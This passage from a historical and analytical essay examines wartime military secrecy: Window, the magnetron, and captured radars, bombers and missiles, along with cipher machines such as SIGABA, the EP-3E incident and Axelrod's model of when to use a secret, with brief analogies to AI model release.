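A four-engined bomber carried seven men, so the largest figure would mean several thousand airmen killed or captured. But these figures don't subtract any later losses from using Window early. If Germany had adapted to Window in 1942, the strips would have had little effect in 1943, and the bombers they saved after Hamburg might have been lost.

Bomber Command flew far more by then, with 23,166 sorties from August to November 1943. At the same rates, Window would have saved between 139 and 394 bombers over those months. If Window would have worked for only four months whenever it was introduced, waiting until the force had grown saved about 50 to 145 more bombers than starting in May 1942 would have. The planners who stockpiled proximity fuzes for a concentrated release reasoned similarly.

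Starting earlier would have been better than the actual timing only if the method had kept working for about seven months, until the end of November 1942, when total sorties reached 23,085. If it would have worked for all fourteen months and then stopped, the delay caused a net loss of 200 to 560 bombers.

The same objection weakens the Chiefs' figure of 286. Bomber Command flew 23,363 sorties from April to July 1943, almost the same number as in the next four months. Introducing a short-lived device in April would mostly have moved the savings from autumn to spring.

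Germany might have taken longer to recover in 1942. Its night fighters depended on close control from the ground, and Herrmann's alternative was still being tested a year later. But controllers improvised the running commentary within three days of the first Hamburg raid, and it needed little more than a radio and pilots who could see. The totals also leave out the added value of saving crews early, since a crew that survived 1942 could fly again and bring its experience to 1943. The strips were still the wrong size in April 1943, but a decision to use them would probably have led someone to fix that sooner.

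Webster and Frankland treated the delay as a last successful bluff by a German bomber force in decline. They were right that the threat of retaliation was exaggerated by late 1942. It is much less clear whether the delay increased bomber losses overall, because the device lost its effectiveness quickly once in use.

### What was left to protect

Germany already had the idea for Window, so the British could not keep it from Germany by withholding the strips. For the first few months they could not be sure of this. From October 1942 they knew it from their own intelligence, but they still waited nine months. During that time, holding back could only avoid giving Germany a reason to start using its own strips.

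This was closer to an unspoken truce than to keeping a secret, and Germany had a much better reason than Britain to leave the strips unused. By Portal's figures for the spring of 1943, Window would have saved about fourteen British bombers for every German one. Germany had few bombers left to protect and many cities within range of British bombers.

Civilians in both countries had something to gain from the truce, because the strips helped whoever was attacking. Morrison's objection makes most sense as a defence of civilians, though it protected people in Hamburg most.

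The foil strips were so simple that each side might have guessed the other had them too. Researchers in Britain, Germany, the United States and Japan all had the idea independently. An AI developer deciding whether to hold back a model can compare it with open-weight models, which anyone can test. But it can't see the methods its rivals keep secret, and some of those may be as easy to reinvent as the strips were.

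## What does an enemy gain from a captured device?

Most captured devices reveal less than a single strip of Window foil did. How much the captors gain depends on whether they want to counter the device or copy it.

### A radar taken for its weaknesses

The Würzburg radar that the British captured in 1942 also helped them build a jammer. On the night of 27 February, 120 paratroopers raided the radar station at Bruneval in northern France, dismantled the set and left by sea with its main parts and a German operator. Two raiders died and the Germans captured six.

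According to Bauer (2004), in *Naxos, the History of a German Mobile Radar Direction Finder 1943-1945*, the parts belonged to a first generation of about 1940 and were already obsolete. The British investigators suspected this, and there was a lot about the set they never understood. This hardly mattered for building a jammer, because they needed to know which frequencies the radar could use and whether it had any protection against interference, and they could learn both from the parts. Engineers adapted existing transmitters into a jammer called Carpet, which broadcast noise on the Würzburg's frequencies. Bombers carried it from late 1943, about twenty months after the raid, and by the end of the war most bombers in the US Eighth Air Force had two.

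Owners who know they have lost a device can change the ones they still have. German planners had given each type of radar a single fixed frequency. After the Bruneval raid, they began an emergency programme to make the frequencies variable so that radar crews could try to tune away from a jammer.

The raid also made the British fear that German paratroopers would do the same to them, so they moved their radar research establishment from the south coast to Malvern, about 100 miles inland. The move delayed several projects, including a new radar called H2S.

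### The dispute over the magnetron

H2S was a radar carried by bombers that drew a rough map of the ground below on a screen. Bomber Command badly needed such a map. By an official estimate, only a tenth of its night sorties before the spring of 1942 had reached the target area. Gee and Oboe, two navigation systems that relied on transmitters in Britain, then helped, but their range of about 220 miles covered the Ruhr and not most of Germany. H2S could be used anywhere because the aircraft carried its own transmitter.

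The transmitter depended on the cavity magnetron, a valve that John Randall and Harry Boot had built at the University of Birmingham in 1940. Electrons circling inside a copper block swept past a ring of cavities and made them resonate, much as blowing across the neck of a bottle makes it sound a note. This produced powerful radio waves about 9 centimetres long, short enough for an antenna that fit under a bomber to form a narrow beam.

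The magnetron's copper block was almost impossible to destroy. Its dimensions set the wavelength, so anyone who found it could measure the most important part of the design. Engineers tried to develop an explosive charge that would wreck it when a bomber went down. Their most successful trial blew a 10-foot hole in the side of a Junkers 88, a German bomber, yet an expert could still work out the magnetron's dimensions from the fragments. After that they settled for a small detonator, which would only stop the enemy from using the magnetron straight away.

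Officials first tried to keep the magnetron secret by requiring H2S radar sets to use the klystron, a weaker and more fragile valve that the Germans were thought to know about already. In tests, the klystron produced only a twentieth to a thirtieth of the magnetron's power. From the same height, a set with a klystron could detect a town 10 miles away, while one with a magnetron could detect a town 35 miles away.

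In June 1942 the bomber carrying the only working H2S crashed, killing everyone aboard. In Web of Stories' *A meeting with Winston Churchill and Robert Renwick*, Bernard Lovell, the physicist who led the H2S team, recalled that Churchill then demanded two squadrons equipped with H2S by October. When Lovell mentioned the crash, Churchill retorted that thirty bombers had been lost over Cologne the night before. On 15 July the air minister ended work on the klystron version and allowed the two squadrons to have magnetrons, but left open whether they could fly them over Germany.

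The Americans were strongly against it. In *The Americans' reaction to the magnetron*, Lovell recalled a very unpleasant meeting with a delegation that included the physicists Isidor Rabi and Edward Purcell. The Americans thought the magnetron could win the war and feared that Germany would use it against the Allies. They also said they had tried to reproduce H2S in the United States and could not make it work.

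The air minister then ruled that the squadrons could not use H2S over enemy territory until the Russians held the line of the Volga. Lovell attributed the ruling partly to the Americans' worries. The condition makes sense if the danger depended on how long the war would last, because a Germany that had beaten the Soviet Union might have had years to exploit a captured set. The H2S team argued that Germany would need two years to develop a centimetre-wave radar even with a captured magnetron, and might already be working on one.

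### The wreck near Rotterdam

Thirteen aircraft took off on the first raid using H2S radar, against Hamburg at the end of January 1943, and six reached the city with their sets working. On the night of 2 February, during the second or third H2S raid, a German fighter shot down a Stirling bomber near Rotterdam. German technicians recovered almost everything in its H2S set except the display.

The Germans found the device just after giving up on the same technology. Hitler had ordered an end to projects that would not be ready for the front within six months. The head of radar development at Telefunken, a leading German electronics firm, thought centimetre waves would bounce off an aircraft like light off a mirror, so too little would return to the radar. The centimetre-wave laboratories closed in November 1942, and on 15 January the air ministry declared the decision irrevocable. The crash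 led Germany to reverse the decision, and by 22 February a committee with full powers was meeting in Berlin to exploit the find.

German engineers already knew about the magnetron itself. Hans Hollmann of Telefunken had filed a patent for one with four cavities in 1935, according to a history from ARMMS, a society of microwave engineers. Soviet researchers had published their own work in April 1940. A Telefunken engineer who collected the wreckage wrote that February that the British magnetron was a copy of a Russian patent, according to Lovell's *A secret report by Hackenberg on the cavity magnetron*.

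The British had therefore been guarding a principle that had already been published. The wreck gave the Germans proof that centimetre-wave radar worked in an aircraft, the wavelength it used, and a set to take apart. Wiener's point about the atomic bomb applies here because German experts had doubted that such radar was worth building.

### Detector first, radar much later

The committee's quickest success was Naxos, a simple receiver that detected H2S transmissions and showed the direction they came from. It needed no magnetron, and its designers could reuse parts from obsolete equipment. The night-fighter version first flew experimentally on 11 September 1943, seven months after the crash. A few dozen were in service by the spring of 1944 and about 280 by the end of July.

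The committee also ordered six copies of H2S and later raised the order to twenty. *The German Wartime Struggle to catch up with Allied Power Magnetron Technology* (Bauer, 2009) traces their progress through the committee's minutes. Members saw the first set from the production batch on 1 June 1943, only four months after the crash.

Making magnetrons in quantity took far longer. In June, Telefunken and Sanitas, a maker of X-ray equipment, together made six a week. Sanitas had reached ten a week by July, but around September bombs destroyed the branch that made them. In December Telefunken could deliver only five a month, while the committee wanted a hundred. Good magnets were so scarce that some copies used British ones. The receivers needed crystal diodes that German firms had to learn to make, and in October the committee had only two of the instruments it needed for measuring receiver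 sensitivity.

The Germans then designed their own version, Berlin A, which took up half the space of H2S and weighed 60 percent less. Telefunken had delivered about 35 by mid-1944, roughly seventeen months after the crash. By then the Luftwaffe was mostly on the defensive and had little use for a bombing aid.

A centimetre-wave radar for night fighters would have been much more dangerous. German trials suggested that blinding one might take 25 times as much foil, so the radar could have undone most of what Window had achieved. But the first sets became operational only in the last months of the war, more than two years after the crash, and about 25 saw service.

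The H2S team's forecast of two years was therefore about right. Bauer blames the delay on bombing and a shortage of engineers rather than a lack of ability. If he is correct, an enemy whose factories were not being bombed might have taken less time.

### What H2S had done by then

Bomber Command used H2S for seven months before the first Naxos test flight. According to Webster and Frankland, H2S, Oboe and the new target-marking bombs were together the basis of the great advance in night bombing in 1943. For the July raids, crews used H2S to mark Hamburg, where the coast and the river stood out clearly. It was much less useful over Berlin, which was so large that echoes filled the screen. That November, crews began using a sharper version there, with a 3-centimetre wavelength.

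Between October 1943 and March 1944, 93 percent of Britain's strategic bombing effort depended on H2S, because the targets lay beyond the range of Oboe. But H2S was crude. In that winter's raids, half the bombs fell within a zone of about two miles, according to official statistics.

The number of bombers lost because of Naxos is uncertain. Bauer calls fighters equipped with it a deadly threat. Dudley Saward, a Bomber Command radar officer, found that losses fell from 4 to 2 percent of sorties while Naxos was in service. This is weak evidence that Naxos was harmless, because by the summer of 1944 many bombers were making shorter flights to France and most had a new display that warned of approaching fighters. Better evidence came from a German crew that landed in England by mistake that July. They told their interrogators that fighters used Naxos for early warning, not to home in on a bomber.

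Naxos also limited crews' use of H2S. In July 1944 a senior signals officer recommended keeping the sets switched off until the bombers were within 40 miles of enemy territory.

Protecting the magnetron may have done the most harm at sea. Patrol aircraft hunting German submarines used an older radar with waves of 1.5 metres. In late 1942 the submarines carried a receiver called Metox that warned them when this radar was near, and Naval History and Heritage Command's *Battle of the Atlantic, Volume 3* reports that the submarines' radio messages plainly showed it was working. Metox could not detect the magnetron's centimetre waves, but patrol aircraft did not begin using them until February and March 1943. Lovell, in *My paper on the story of the magnetron*, estimated that secrecy had delayed the new radar by six months and led to the loss of nearly a million tons of merchant shipping.

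Lovell called the figure "just calculation", and it is hard to know how much of the delay secrecy caused. Officials worried about losing a magnetron over enemy territory, but they thought the Germans were very unlikely to recover one from a patrol aircraft. The months spent on the klystron may have mattered more than the limit on where bombers could fly, because the sea and land versions shared components. If so, much of the harm from trying to make a safer H2S fell on the service flying patrol aircraft, which had little need for a safer version.

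### A bomber copied part by part

The Soviet Union had a much better specimen when it copied the B-29, the most advanced American bomber of the war. The United States had refused to supply any, but three made emergency landings in the Soviet Far East between July and November 1944, after raids on Japanese targets. The Soviet Union was not yet at war with Japan, so it interned the crews, and it kept the aircraft.

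In June 1945 Stalin ordered the designer Andrei Tupolev to copy the B-29 within two years. Tupolev's engineers took one plane apart, kept another whole for reference and flew the third. They had to measure and draw about 105,000 parts, then find Soviet factories that could make them. About 900 factories and institutes took part.

Even the sheet metal was hard to copy, because American mills rolled it in fractions of an inch and Soviet mills used millimetres. The engineers had to choose between slightly thicker and slightly thinner metal all over the aircraft. The finished bomber, the Tu-4, was only about 1 percent heavier than the B-29. It had Soviet guns and a Soviet engine rather than copies of the American ones. The engine's designers had learned their trade on engines built under licence from Wright, which also made the B-29's engines.

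The Tu-4 first flew in May 1947, 34 months after the first B-29 landed in the Soviet Union, and entered service in 1949. Factories built about 850. The Soviet Union had put enormous effort into copying a propeller-driven bomber that jet fighters were by then making obsolete. But it now had a bomber that could carry an atomic bomb, and its industry had learned to make many of the materials and instruments in a modern aircraft.

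### A missile that failed to explode

The Sidewinder was a small American missile that steered towards the heat of an aircraft's engine. Taiwanese pilots were the first to use it in combat, against Chinese MiG-17 fighters over the Taiwan Strait on 24 September 1958. At least one missile failed to explode. In the best-known account, it lodged in a MiG and the pilot flew home with it, while in others the Chinese recovered it from the ground. After some delay, China gave a missile to the Soviet Union, and the Soviet copy, the K-13, entered limited service in about 1960.

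A missile would have been quicker to copy than a bomber in any case, but the Sidewinder was also unusually simple. Its designers kept it from rolling by putting a small notched wheel on each tail fin. The passing air spun the wheels, which acted as gyroscopes, so the missile needed no separate system to control its roll. An engineer could see how this worked by looking at it. Soviet designers already had an air-to-air missile in service, so they knew how to make most of the parts and mainly needed a better way to arrange them. Gennady Sokolovsky, one of the engineers, later compared the Sidewinder to a university course in building missiles.

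The United States lost much of the Sidewinder's secret on the missile's first day in combat, when an ally was using it. Within a decade, Soviet-built fighters were firing copies of it at American aircraft over Vietnam.

### Are modern weapons too complex to copy?

Andrea Gilli, of the NATO Defense College, and Mauro Gilli, of the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology, think such copies have become much harder to make. Their 2019 paper, *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argues that imitation no longer saves much time or money. It disputes a common view in international relations that a country that starts behind has an advantage because it can use research others paid for.

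They argue that as weapons gain more parts, and more ways for those parts to affect one another, very small flaws can make the whole weapon fail or expose it to countermeasures. Designers find these flaws through years of testing, and a stolen drawing shows the solution but not the failures that led to it. An imitator whose materials or tools differ even slightly will meet new problems, and needs laboratories, suppliers and experienced engineers to solve them. A country that has all of these could have designed much of the weapon itself.

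The Gillis compare two attempts to catch up. In 1906, Britain completed HMS Dreadnought, a battleship that outclassed every earlier one, and Germany had a comparable ship in service three years later. Despite extensive spying, China has had much more trouble matching American stealth fighters, which are designed to reflect very little radar. Jet engines have been a particular weakness. In The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), the Gillis point out that even a 0.1 percent chance of engine failure is unacceptable in a single-engine fighter.

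China developed the J-15, a fighter for aircraft carriers, with the help of an unfinished prototype of the Russian Su-33 that it bought from Ukraine in about 2001. The J-15 entered service roughly twelve years after that purchase, and it still relied on Russian engines.

Much of what an imitator lacks is tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and do not or cannot write down. In the 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of gas laser. None succeeded from written instructions alone, and every laboratory that succeeded had been in contact with people who already had a working laser.

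German engineers ran into the same difficulty with H2S. On a test flight in July 1943, their first copy had a range of 6 kilometres, although they thought it should reach at least 20. The fourth copy, built to the same design, managed 60 to 70. In 1944 they restored a set from a bomber that had crashed near Wiesbaden, and it gave far better pictures than the sets they had captured earlier. Nobody knew why, so one committee member suggested swapping its modules one at a time to find out.

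Even friends who had the specimen struggled. The Americans had possessed a magnetron since 1940, and British colleagues had gone over to help them, yet they could not get H2S to work in 1942. Lovell told Web of Stories that they later asked for British sets and soon produced an excellent 3-centimetre version of their own. Practice solved what a sample and instructions had not. (A thief who steals an AI model's weights can skip this stage, because the weights run as they are.)

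Two other scholars of military technology replied to the Gillis' article, and their replies appeared with the Gillis' response in *Correspondence* (Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues, 2019). China's continued reliance on imitation is a difficulty for the Gillis' argument. MITRE's *Arming the Eagle, Outpacing the Dragon* (2022) found that the Chinese military spent most of its technical attention and resources on using inventions from elsewhere, by reverse engineering, buying or stealing them and by drawing on civilian industry. This doesn't refute the Gillis, since a country can rely on a strategy that still leaves it behind. But Chinese planners presumably thought imitation was cheaper than starting from nothing.

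China's progress since then is a more serious problem. Its J-20 stealth fighter entered service in 2017, twelve years after the American F-22. By the mid-2020s China had built more than 200, the later ones with Chinese engines. Outsiders can't easily tell how closely the J-20 matches the F-22 or how much stolen data contributed to it. The Gillis may be right that copying the best aircraft takes a decade or more of hard work, but a rival willing to do it can still succeed. It may also settle for a worse aircraft that it can build in large numbers.

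The argument that captured technology is hard to imitate is much less reassuring about countermeasures. A file showing which radar frequencies a stealth fighter was designed to evade would be little help to someone building the fighter, but could be very useful to someone designing a radar to find it.

The table measures the time from acquisition to service, except where it gives another milestone.

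| What the captor obtained | What came of it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Würzburg radar parts, 1942 | Carpet jammer | About 20 months |
| H2S radar, 1943 | First copy from the production batch | 4 months |
| H2S radar, 1943 | Naxos detector for night fighters | 7 months to first test flight |
| H2S radar, 1943 | Berlin A mapping radar | About 17 months to deliver 35 |
| H2S radar, 1943 | Centimetre-wave radar for night fighters | About 2 years |
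| B-29 bombers, 1944 | Tu-4 bomber | 34 months to first flight, about 5 years to service |
| Sidewinder missile, 1958 | K-13 missile | About 2 years |
| Su-33 prototype, bought about 2001 | J-15 fighter, with Russian engines | About 12 years |

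## How have armed forces used secret equipment while limiting its exposure?

During the Second World War, the US Army protected its best cipher machine partly by giving most of its units a worse one. The better machine, SIGABA, used wired rotors whose irregular movement changed the cipher with every letter. Divisions and higher headquarters had SIGABA, while units from division down to battalion had the M-209, a small, hand-cranked Swedish design. *The American M-209 cipher machine* (2024), a history based on wartime records, puts M-209 production at more than 140,000. There were only about 10,000 SIGABAs at the end of the war.

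The split was partly practical. A SIGABA weighed 100 pounds and normally ran on electricity, so few battalions could have carried one into action. But the Army also guarded it closely. A War Department order, later released by NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, allowed the machine ashore in foreign territory only where enough armed Americans were present to protect it. If a machine was provided for allies' use, an American liaison officer had to accompany it and keep them from seeing it.

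Even Britain learned nothing about SIGABA's design. Churchill's messages to Roosevelt went to the American embassy in London, where Americans enciphered them. According to *The SIGABA / ECM II Cipher Machine* (Mucklow, 2015), the Americans also built 631 simplified SIGABAs and about 8,000 adapters so the two armies could exchange messages through Britain's weaker system, Typex.

Capturing a SIGABA would not by itself have let an enemy read its messages. Its designers followed the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 rule that a cipher should stay safe even when the enemy knows how the machine works. Only the key, a setting that operators can easily change, has to stay secret. An enemy who knew the wiring of every rotor would still have faced about 2¹⁰⁷ possible settings. After the war, American cryptologists worried more that another country would copy the design to protect its own messages.

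### What the weaker machine gave away

The M-209 had even more possible settings, about 2¹⁷⁴, but one common mistake, starting two messages from the same setting, made most of them irrelevant. The machine generated a long series of shifts, one for each letter of the message. With A as 0 and Z as 25, it turned a letter P into C = 25 − P + D (mod 26), where D is the shift. Two messages that began from the same setting had the same D at each position, so subtracting one from the other removed the shift and left C₁ − C₂ = P₂ − P₁. A codebreaker could then guess a word in one message and check whether it produced sensible text in the other. With enough text, he could recover the machine's settings and read everything else sent on that day's key.

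William Friedman, the Army's chief cryptologist, had opposed the M-209 for this reason. He expected operators to make the mistake often enough to endanger even messages that others had enciphered correctly. The Germans broke the encryption when an operator sent a message twice from the same setting with slightly different wording. The message was also more than 700 letters long, although the rules allowed 250.

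The US Army had accepted some risk that the Germans would read its tactical messages, because most were useless to an enemy within hours. Crypto Museum reports that the Germans occasionally broke a message in about four hours but typically needed days or weeks. Hans-Peter Luzius, a German army codebreaker, guessed after the war that they had broken about 10 percent of the keys. He remembered only one occasion when they could read the traffic as it was sent, after they had captured keys in Italy and American units went on using them.

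German codebreakers made no progress with SIGABA and gave up in September 1944. The M-209 probably helped by keeping routine messages off SIGABA, since more traffic gives codebreakers more to work with. Nobody has a good estimate of how many soldiers died because the Germans read M-209 messages.

### A truck in Colmar

The rule about armed guards failed in February 1945 in Colmar, a French town that German troops had left a few days earlier. The men who should have set up a guarded truck park had not arrived. Signallers of the 28th Infantry Division parked a truck in the street overnight with a SIGABA locked in a safe, and by morning the truck was gone.

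*The Colmar Incident*, an NSA account, describes the search that followed. Commands across Europe stopped using several cipher systems and switched to landlines, couriers and reserve systems. Eisenhower gave the search top priority. On 9 March searchers found the truck in a wood about 45 miles away and the safe containing the SIGABA in a stream. Eleven days later they recovered a second safe, which held the spare rotors. Nobody appeared to have opened either safe. Two Frenchmen eventually explained that a farmer they knew had taken the truck to move his furniture.

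The second safe also held two 55-pound thermite bombs and blocks of TNT, which the crew was supposed to use if the enemy came close. These explosives did not protect the safe from theft at night. They also nearly hurt the Americans when officers in Paris gathered to watch someone cut the safe open with a torch, but the torch ran out of oxygen after cutting about two inches.

Panic could also make the bombs useless. NSA's *A CBI SIGABA Near-Miss* (2018) describes how the code-room staff at an American airstrip in China fled in May 1944 after a false report of Japanese paratroopers. Nobody thought to destroy the SIGABAs. One man ran off with a set of rotors and drowned when his boat capsized.

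After Colmar, the Americans could at least replace the rotors a thief might have studied. Each SIGABA had a reserve set in case the enemy obtained the first. Mucklow reports that after a suspected loss late in the war, probably this one, the services made another fifteen rotors for every machine, or about 150,000 in all.

### Weaker versions for export

The Soviet Union also kept its best equipment for its own forces. Many foreign customers who bought the MiG-23 fighter in the 1970s received the MiG-23MS, which had the radar of an older aircraft and no missile that could hit a target beyond the pilot's sight. Egypt bought some, then broke with Moscow and passed several to the United States, whose pilots flew them in secret mock combat. The Americans learned how the aircraft handled but did not get the better radar in the Soviet air force's version. The weaker export version also put the customers'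 pilots at a disadvantage against opponents with longer-range missiles.

Customers may also refuse a weaker version. In 1977 President Carter restricted exports of front-line American weapons, mainly to slow the arms trade. General Dynamics responded by offering an F-16 with an older engine, and Northrop spent more than a billion dollars developing another export fighter, the F-20. Neither model found a buyer. After President Reagan relaxed the policy, customers could hope to buy the standard F-16.

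### Intelligence for a few commanders

The British could not give their generals a weaker version of Ultra, the intelligence they obtained by breaking German ciphers such as Enigma, because its value depended on its accuracy. Acting on a report of a German plan could reveal where the report came from. If the Germans had become suspicious, they could have changed their ciphers within weeks.

Small teams called Special Liaison Units therefore carried Ultra to the main headquarters in the field, generally those of an army or higher. An officer showed each message to the commander or one of the few others with clearance, then took it back and destroyed it. People who knew the secret were not supposed to go where the enemy might capture them. Commanders who knew about a target only from Ultra had to provide another plausible source for the information before attacking. In the Mediterranean, the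 British often sent a reconnaissance aircraft to fly within sight of an Axis convoy before sinking it.

The rules protecting decrypted German messages may have contributed to the loss of Crete. In May 1941 decrypts gave General Bernard Freyberg, who commanded the island's defence, the outline of the German airborne attack. He did not move enough troops to hold Maleme airfield, and its capture decided the battle. His son later wrote that Freyberg had orders not to move troops unless a second source confirmed the intelligence. The historian Antony Beevor argued instead that Freyberg misread a decrypt and expected the main attack from the sea. If Beevor is right, secrecy still did some harm, because few people around Freyberg could see the message and correct him.

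The secret survived the war, although Allied commanders sometimes took large risks with it. In 1943 American aircraft used decrypts to hunt the submarines that refuelled other U-boats in the Atlantic, and the British feared that so many losses at remote meeting points would expose Ultra. German investigators repeatedly examined such losses and concluded that Enigma was safe, so the secret's survival owed something to German overconfidence as well as to the rules. The public did not learn about Ultra until 1974.

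### Keeping the best fighters from allies

Since 1997, US law has prohibited exports of the F-22 stealth fighter to keep its technology from leaking through a buyer. Japan wanted to buy it for years but ordered the F-35 instead in 2011. F-22 production ended after 187 operational aircraft. In 2017, the Air Force told Congress that another 194 would cost about $50 billion, including about $10 billion to restart production.

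Foreign orders might have kept the F-22 factory open, but it is hard to judge how much the export ban contributed to its closure. The Pentagon ended production mainly because it had other priorities, and an export version would have needed expensive changes. The ban also could not protect data on American computers. In 2016 Su Bin, a Chinese businessman, pleaded guilty to conspiring with hackers in China who stole files on American military aircraft. Prosecutors said the F-22 was among the hackers' targets.

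Files alone would do little to help a country build a stealth aircraft, as the Gillis argue, but they could help it detect one. *Lessons from Stealth for Emerging Technologies* (Westwick, 2021) reports that the Americans set out in the 1970s to cut the distance at which radar could detect a plane by a factor of ten. The reflection needed for detection rises with the fourth power of distance, so they had to make the plane reflect 10,000 times less. By the same rule, a radar operator who finds a frequency or angle at which the plane reflects 16 times more can detect it from twice as far away.

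The United States gave this kind of reason for removing Turkey from the F-35 programme in July 2019, days after Turkey received its first Russian S-400 air-defence equipment. The White House said the F-35 could not coexist with a Russian "intelligence collection platform". An S-400 crew in Turkey could have tracked the same fighters on routine flights for years while knowing their exact positions, and Russia might have obtained the radar recordings.

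Turkey had planned to buy 100 F-35s and made about 900 of the aircraft's parts. The Pentagon expected that moving this work elsewhere would cost it $500 million to $600 million and that Turkish firms would lose more than $9 billion over the life of the programme. Turkey called its removal unfair and proposed a joint group to study the risk. Russia already had S-400s in Syria, near where Israel flew its F-35s, which weakens the American argument. But Russia would learn less from occasional glimpses of Israeli aircraft than from years of tracking F-35s from inside Turkey. The removal probably reduced the risk, and it also left a NATO ally with older fighters and Russian missiles.

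### Settings saved for a war

Radars, radios and jammers often have wartime reserve modes, which are frequencies, signal patterns or procedures that their owners avoid using in peacetime. Other countries constantly record military signals and use the recordings to design jammers and program receivers that warn pilots of radar. An unrecorded pattern may evade both, at least for the first days of a war.

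Limiting use can also protect codes. After 1945, according to the NSA, American cryptographers worried that continuing to use the SIGABA cipher machine would expose it, because details of its workings might spread and foreign codebreakers would have more messages to study. The services gradually withdrew the machines from exposed posts and replaced them with a weaker machine called SIGROD.

A reserve mode requires little extra equipment, but crews get less chance to practise with it in the open. Good public evidence of how well reserve modes work is scarce, since a mode that works is worth keeping secret. These modes clearly depend on keeping test signals away from eavesdroppers. In 2001, an EP-3E, an American aircraft that collected such signals, was carrying papers which showed that the United States had already obtained data on an advanced Chinese communications system still in development.

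### Twenty-four people and an axe

China got those papers on 1 April 2001, after a Chinese fighter collided with the EP-3E about 70 miles from Hainan Island. The American plane fell more than 8,000 feet before the pilot regained partial control. It landed at a Chinese airfield 29 minutes after the collision, and the crew of 24 stayed aboard for about 26 more minutes. Investigators from the armed services and NSA wrote a secret report that July, which The Intercept published as *10th Anniversary Edition EP-3 Damage Assessment* (2017).

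The investigators rated the damage to American ciphers as low. The designers of the aircraft's cipher equipment had assumed that an enemy would capture some of it one day, so they made each machine useless for reading American messages without a key, which normally changed every day. The crew threw most of the keys into the sea. Within 15 hours of the landing, the United States had replaced all of the keys except a worldwide one for GPS, the satellite navigation system.

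The equipment for eavesdropping on others had no such protection. Its security depended on the crew destroying it in time, and *10th Anniversary Edition EP-3 Damage Assessment* reports that the destruction went badly. Only one of the 24 crew members had ever taken part in a destruction drill in the air, and eight had no training in destroying the equipment. The plane carried no shredder. The crew attacked laptops with a blunt fire axe about 16 inches long, and smashed the displays on larger equipment but left the important processors behind them intact. Someone used the metal box of cipher keys as a hammer until it burst open and scattered its contents.

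The crew could hardly hear orders over the noise. Many did not know the pilot had decided to land rather than come down in the sea. The officer responsible for the eavesdropping material expected it to sink with the aircraft and decided not to throw it out. A laptop with software for analysing foreign signals was stowed undamaged in the galley. Another computer, which could decode 40 kinds of data signal from radars and weapons around the world, survived being thrown on the floor. Cutting the power to a recorder locked its tape of Chinese naval communications inside, and China kept the tape.

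The investigators thought the crew had enough time to throw everything sensitive overboard. They called the crew's protection of secret material poor, but also blamed the commands that had sent the crew out unprepared. But the version the Navy released found no fault with the crew and recommended regular drills, CBS News reported.

Much of what the crew failed to destroy didn't need to be on board. They had brought notes on Russia, North Korea, India and the Persian Gulf, and papers naming several dozen employees of the NSA and of a Navy listening post in Japan. Nobody had a full list of the files on the computers. Leaving this material at base would have protected it without the crew having to destroy it.

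The investigators rated the damage to American eavesdropping on China as low overall and medium for missions by aircraft and ships. By July they had seen no change in Chinese communications, though three months was too short to be reassuring. They found signs, some visible only under a microscope, that Chinese engineers had tried to reverse engineer circuit boards and chips. In The Intercept's *Snowden Documents Reveal Scope of Secrets Exposed to China* (2017), the intelligence historian Jeffrey Richelson thought the loss might not have been seismic for American intelligence.

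The report urged the services to rely less on destroying equipment and more on encrypting data or rapidly overwriting disks. Engineers call such features anti-tamper design when they build them into a weapon to stop a captor from studying it. They can work without anyone breaking the equipment by hand, provided that they activate automatically or somebody has time to press a button.

### Which measures work when people panic?

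The measures that worked best required little from the people nearest the enemy. Battalions never had SIGABA machines, so they could not lose them. Destroying equipment with the axe or the thermite bombs depended on quick, correct action by frightened people who had rarely practised it, and sometimes the people who were supposed to do it were not there.

| Measure | What people must do for it to work | Who has worse equipment |
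|---|---|---|
| Weaker version (M-209, MiG-23MS) | Nothing at the moment of capture | Front-line units or foreign customers |
| Few users (Ultra) | Keep quiet and disguise the source every time | Commanders without access |
| Export ban or removal (F-22, F-35) | Nothing at the moment of capture | Allies |
| Wartime reserve modes | Avoid using them in peacetime, then switch over correctly | Nobody, but crews get less practice |
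| Destruct charges and axes | Act quickly in an emergency | Nobody |
| Replaceable keys | Notice the loss and send out new keys | Nobody |

Replaceable keys are the most attractive of these, because people far from the emergency can replace them and nobody has to go without good equipment. But this only works if someone notices the loss. Everybody knew at once when the EP-3E landed in China, whereas the American units in Italy kept using keys that the Germans had captured. New keys also don't stop an enemy from copying the machine, so the Americans kept guarding SIGABA after the war.

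Withholding good equipment from allies can endanger the owner too. In a lecture that NSA released, Friedman said that German fighter commanders learned from weak Soviet communications when American bombers were coming to raid the Romanian oil fields at Ploesti, and he blamed this for the loss of several hundred bombers. He gave no breakdown of the losses, and many other things made Ploesti dangerous, so the number is doubtful. But he was right that an ally who knows your plans can give them away through a bad cipher, however good your own machine is.

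## When is a secret worth more used than kept?

Commanders who received Ultra had to decide, for each convoy, whether sinking it was worth the risk that Germany would change its ciphers. The political scientist Robert Axelrod looked for a general rule for such decisions in *The Rational Timing of Surprise* (1979). Using a double agent, a broken code or a new weapon tends to reveal it, so the owner has to choose between using it now and saving it for a possibly greater occasion later.

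Axelrod illustrated the choice with a die game. The player pays for each roll, then either takes the payout or rolls again. The winnings he lists fit a payout of $3 per spot and a charge of $3.50 per roll. A player who accepts any roll wins $7 on average. Waiting for a three or better raises the average to $8.25, the highest possible, while holding out for a six loses an average of $3. Axelrod proved that the best policy in his model of surprise is also to set a threshold and act whenever the stakes reach it.

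### The model

In 2014 Axelrod and his colleague Rumen Iliev adapted the idea to computer attacks. Their main example of a secret was the zero-day exploit, a way to take advantage of a software flaw that nobody has yet reported. Axelrod and Iliev, in *Timing of cyber conflict*, divide time into periods, such as years, and use four quantities:

- The stakes, s, are what the owner would gain by using the secret in this period. The owner knows today's stakes, but for later periods knows only how likely each level is.
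- Stealth, S, is the probability that the secret survives a period in which the owner uses it.
- Persistence, P, is the probability that it survives a period in which the owner leaves it unused.
- The discount, w, is what a gain of 1 in the next period is worth today.

The owner uses the secret whenever s reaches a threshold T. If G(T) is the average stake on those occasions, the secret's value V is

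V = Pr(s ≥ T)[G(T) + wSV] + [1 − Pr(s ≥ T)]wPV.

The first part covers periods when the stakes are high enough to use the secret. The owner gains G(T) on average and has a chance S of still holding a secret worth V in the next period. In all other periods, the owner gains nothing but has a higher chance, P, of keeping the secret.

Axelrod and Iliev found the best thresholds by comparing values in tables, but a formula follows from their equation. Using the secret now yields s + wSV, and waiting yields wPV. The two are equal at the best threshold, so

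T = w(P − S)V.

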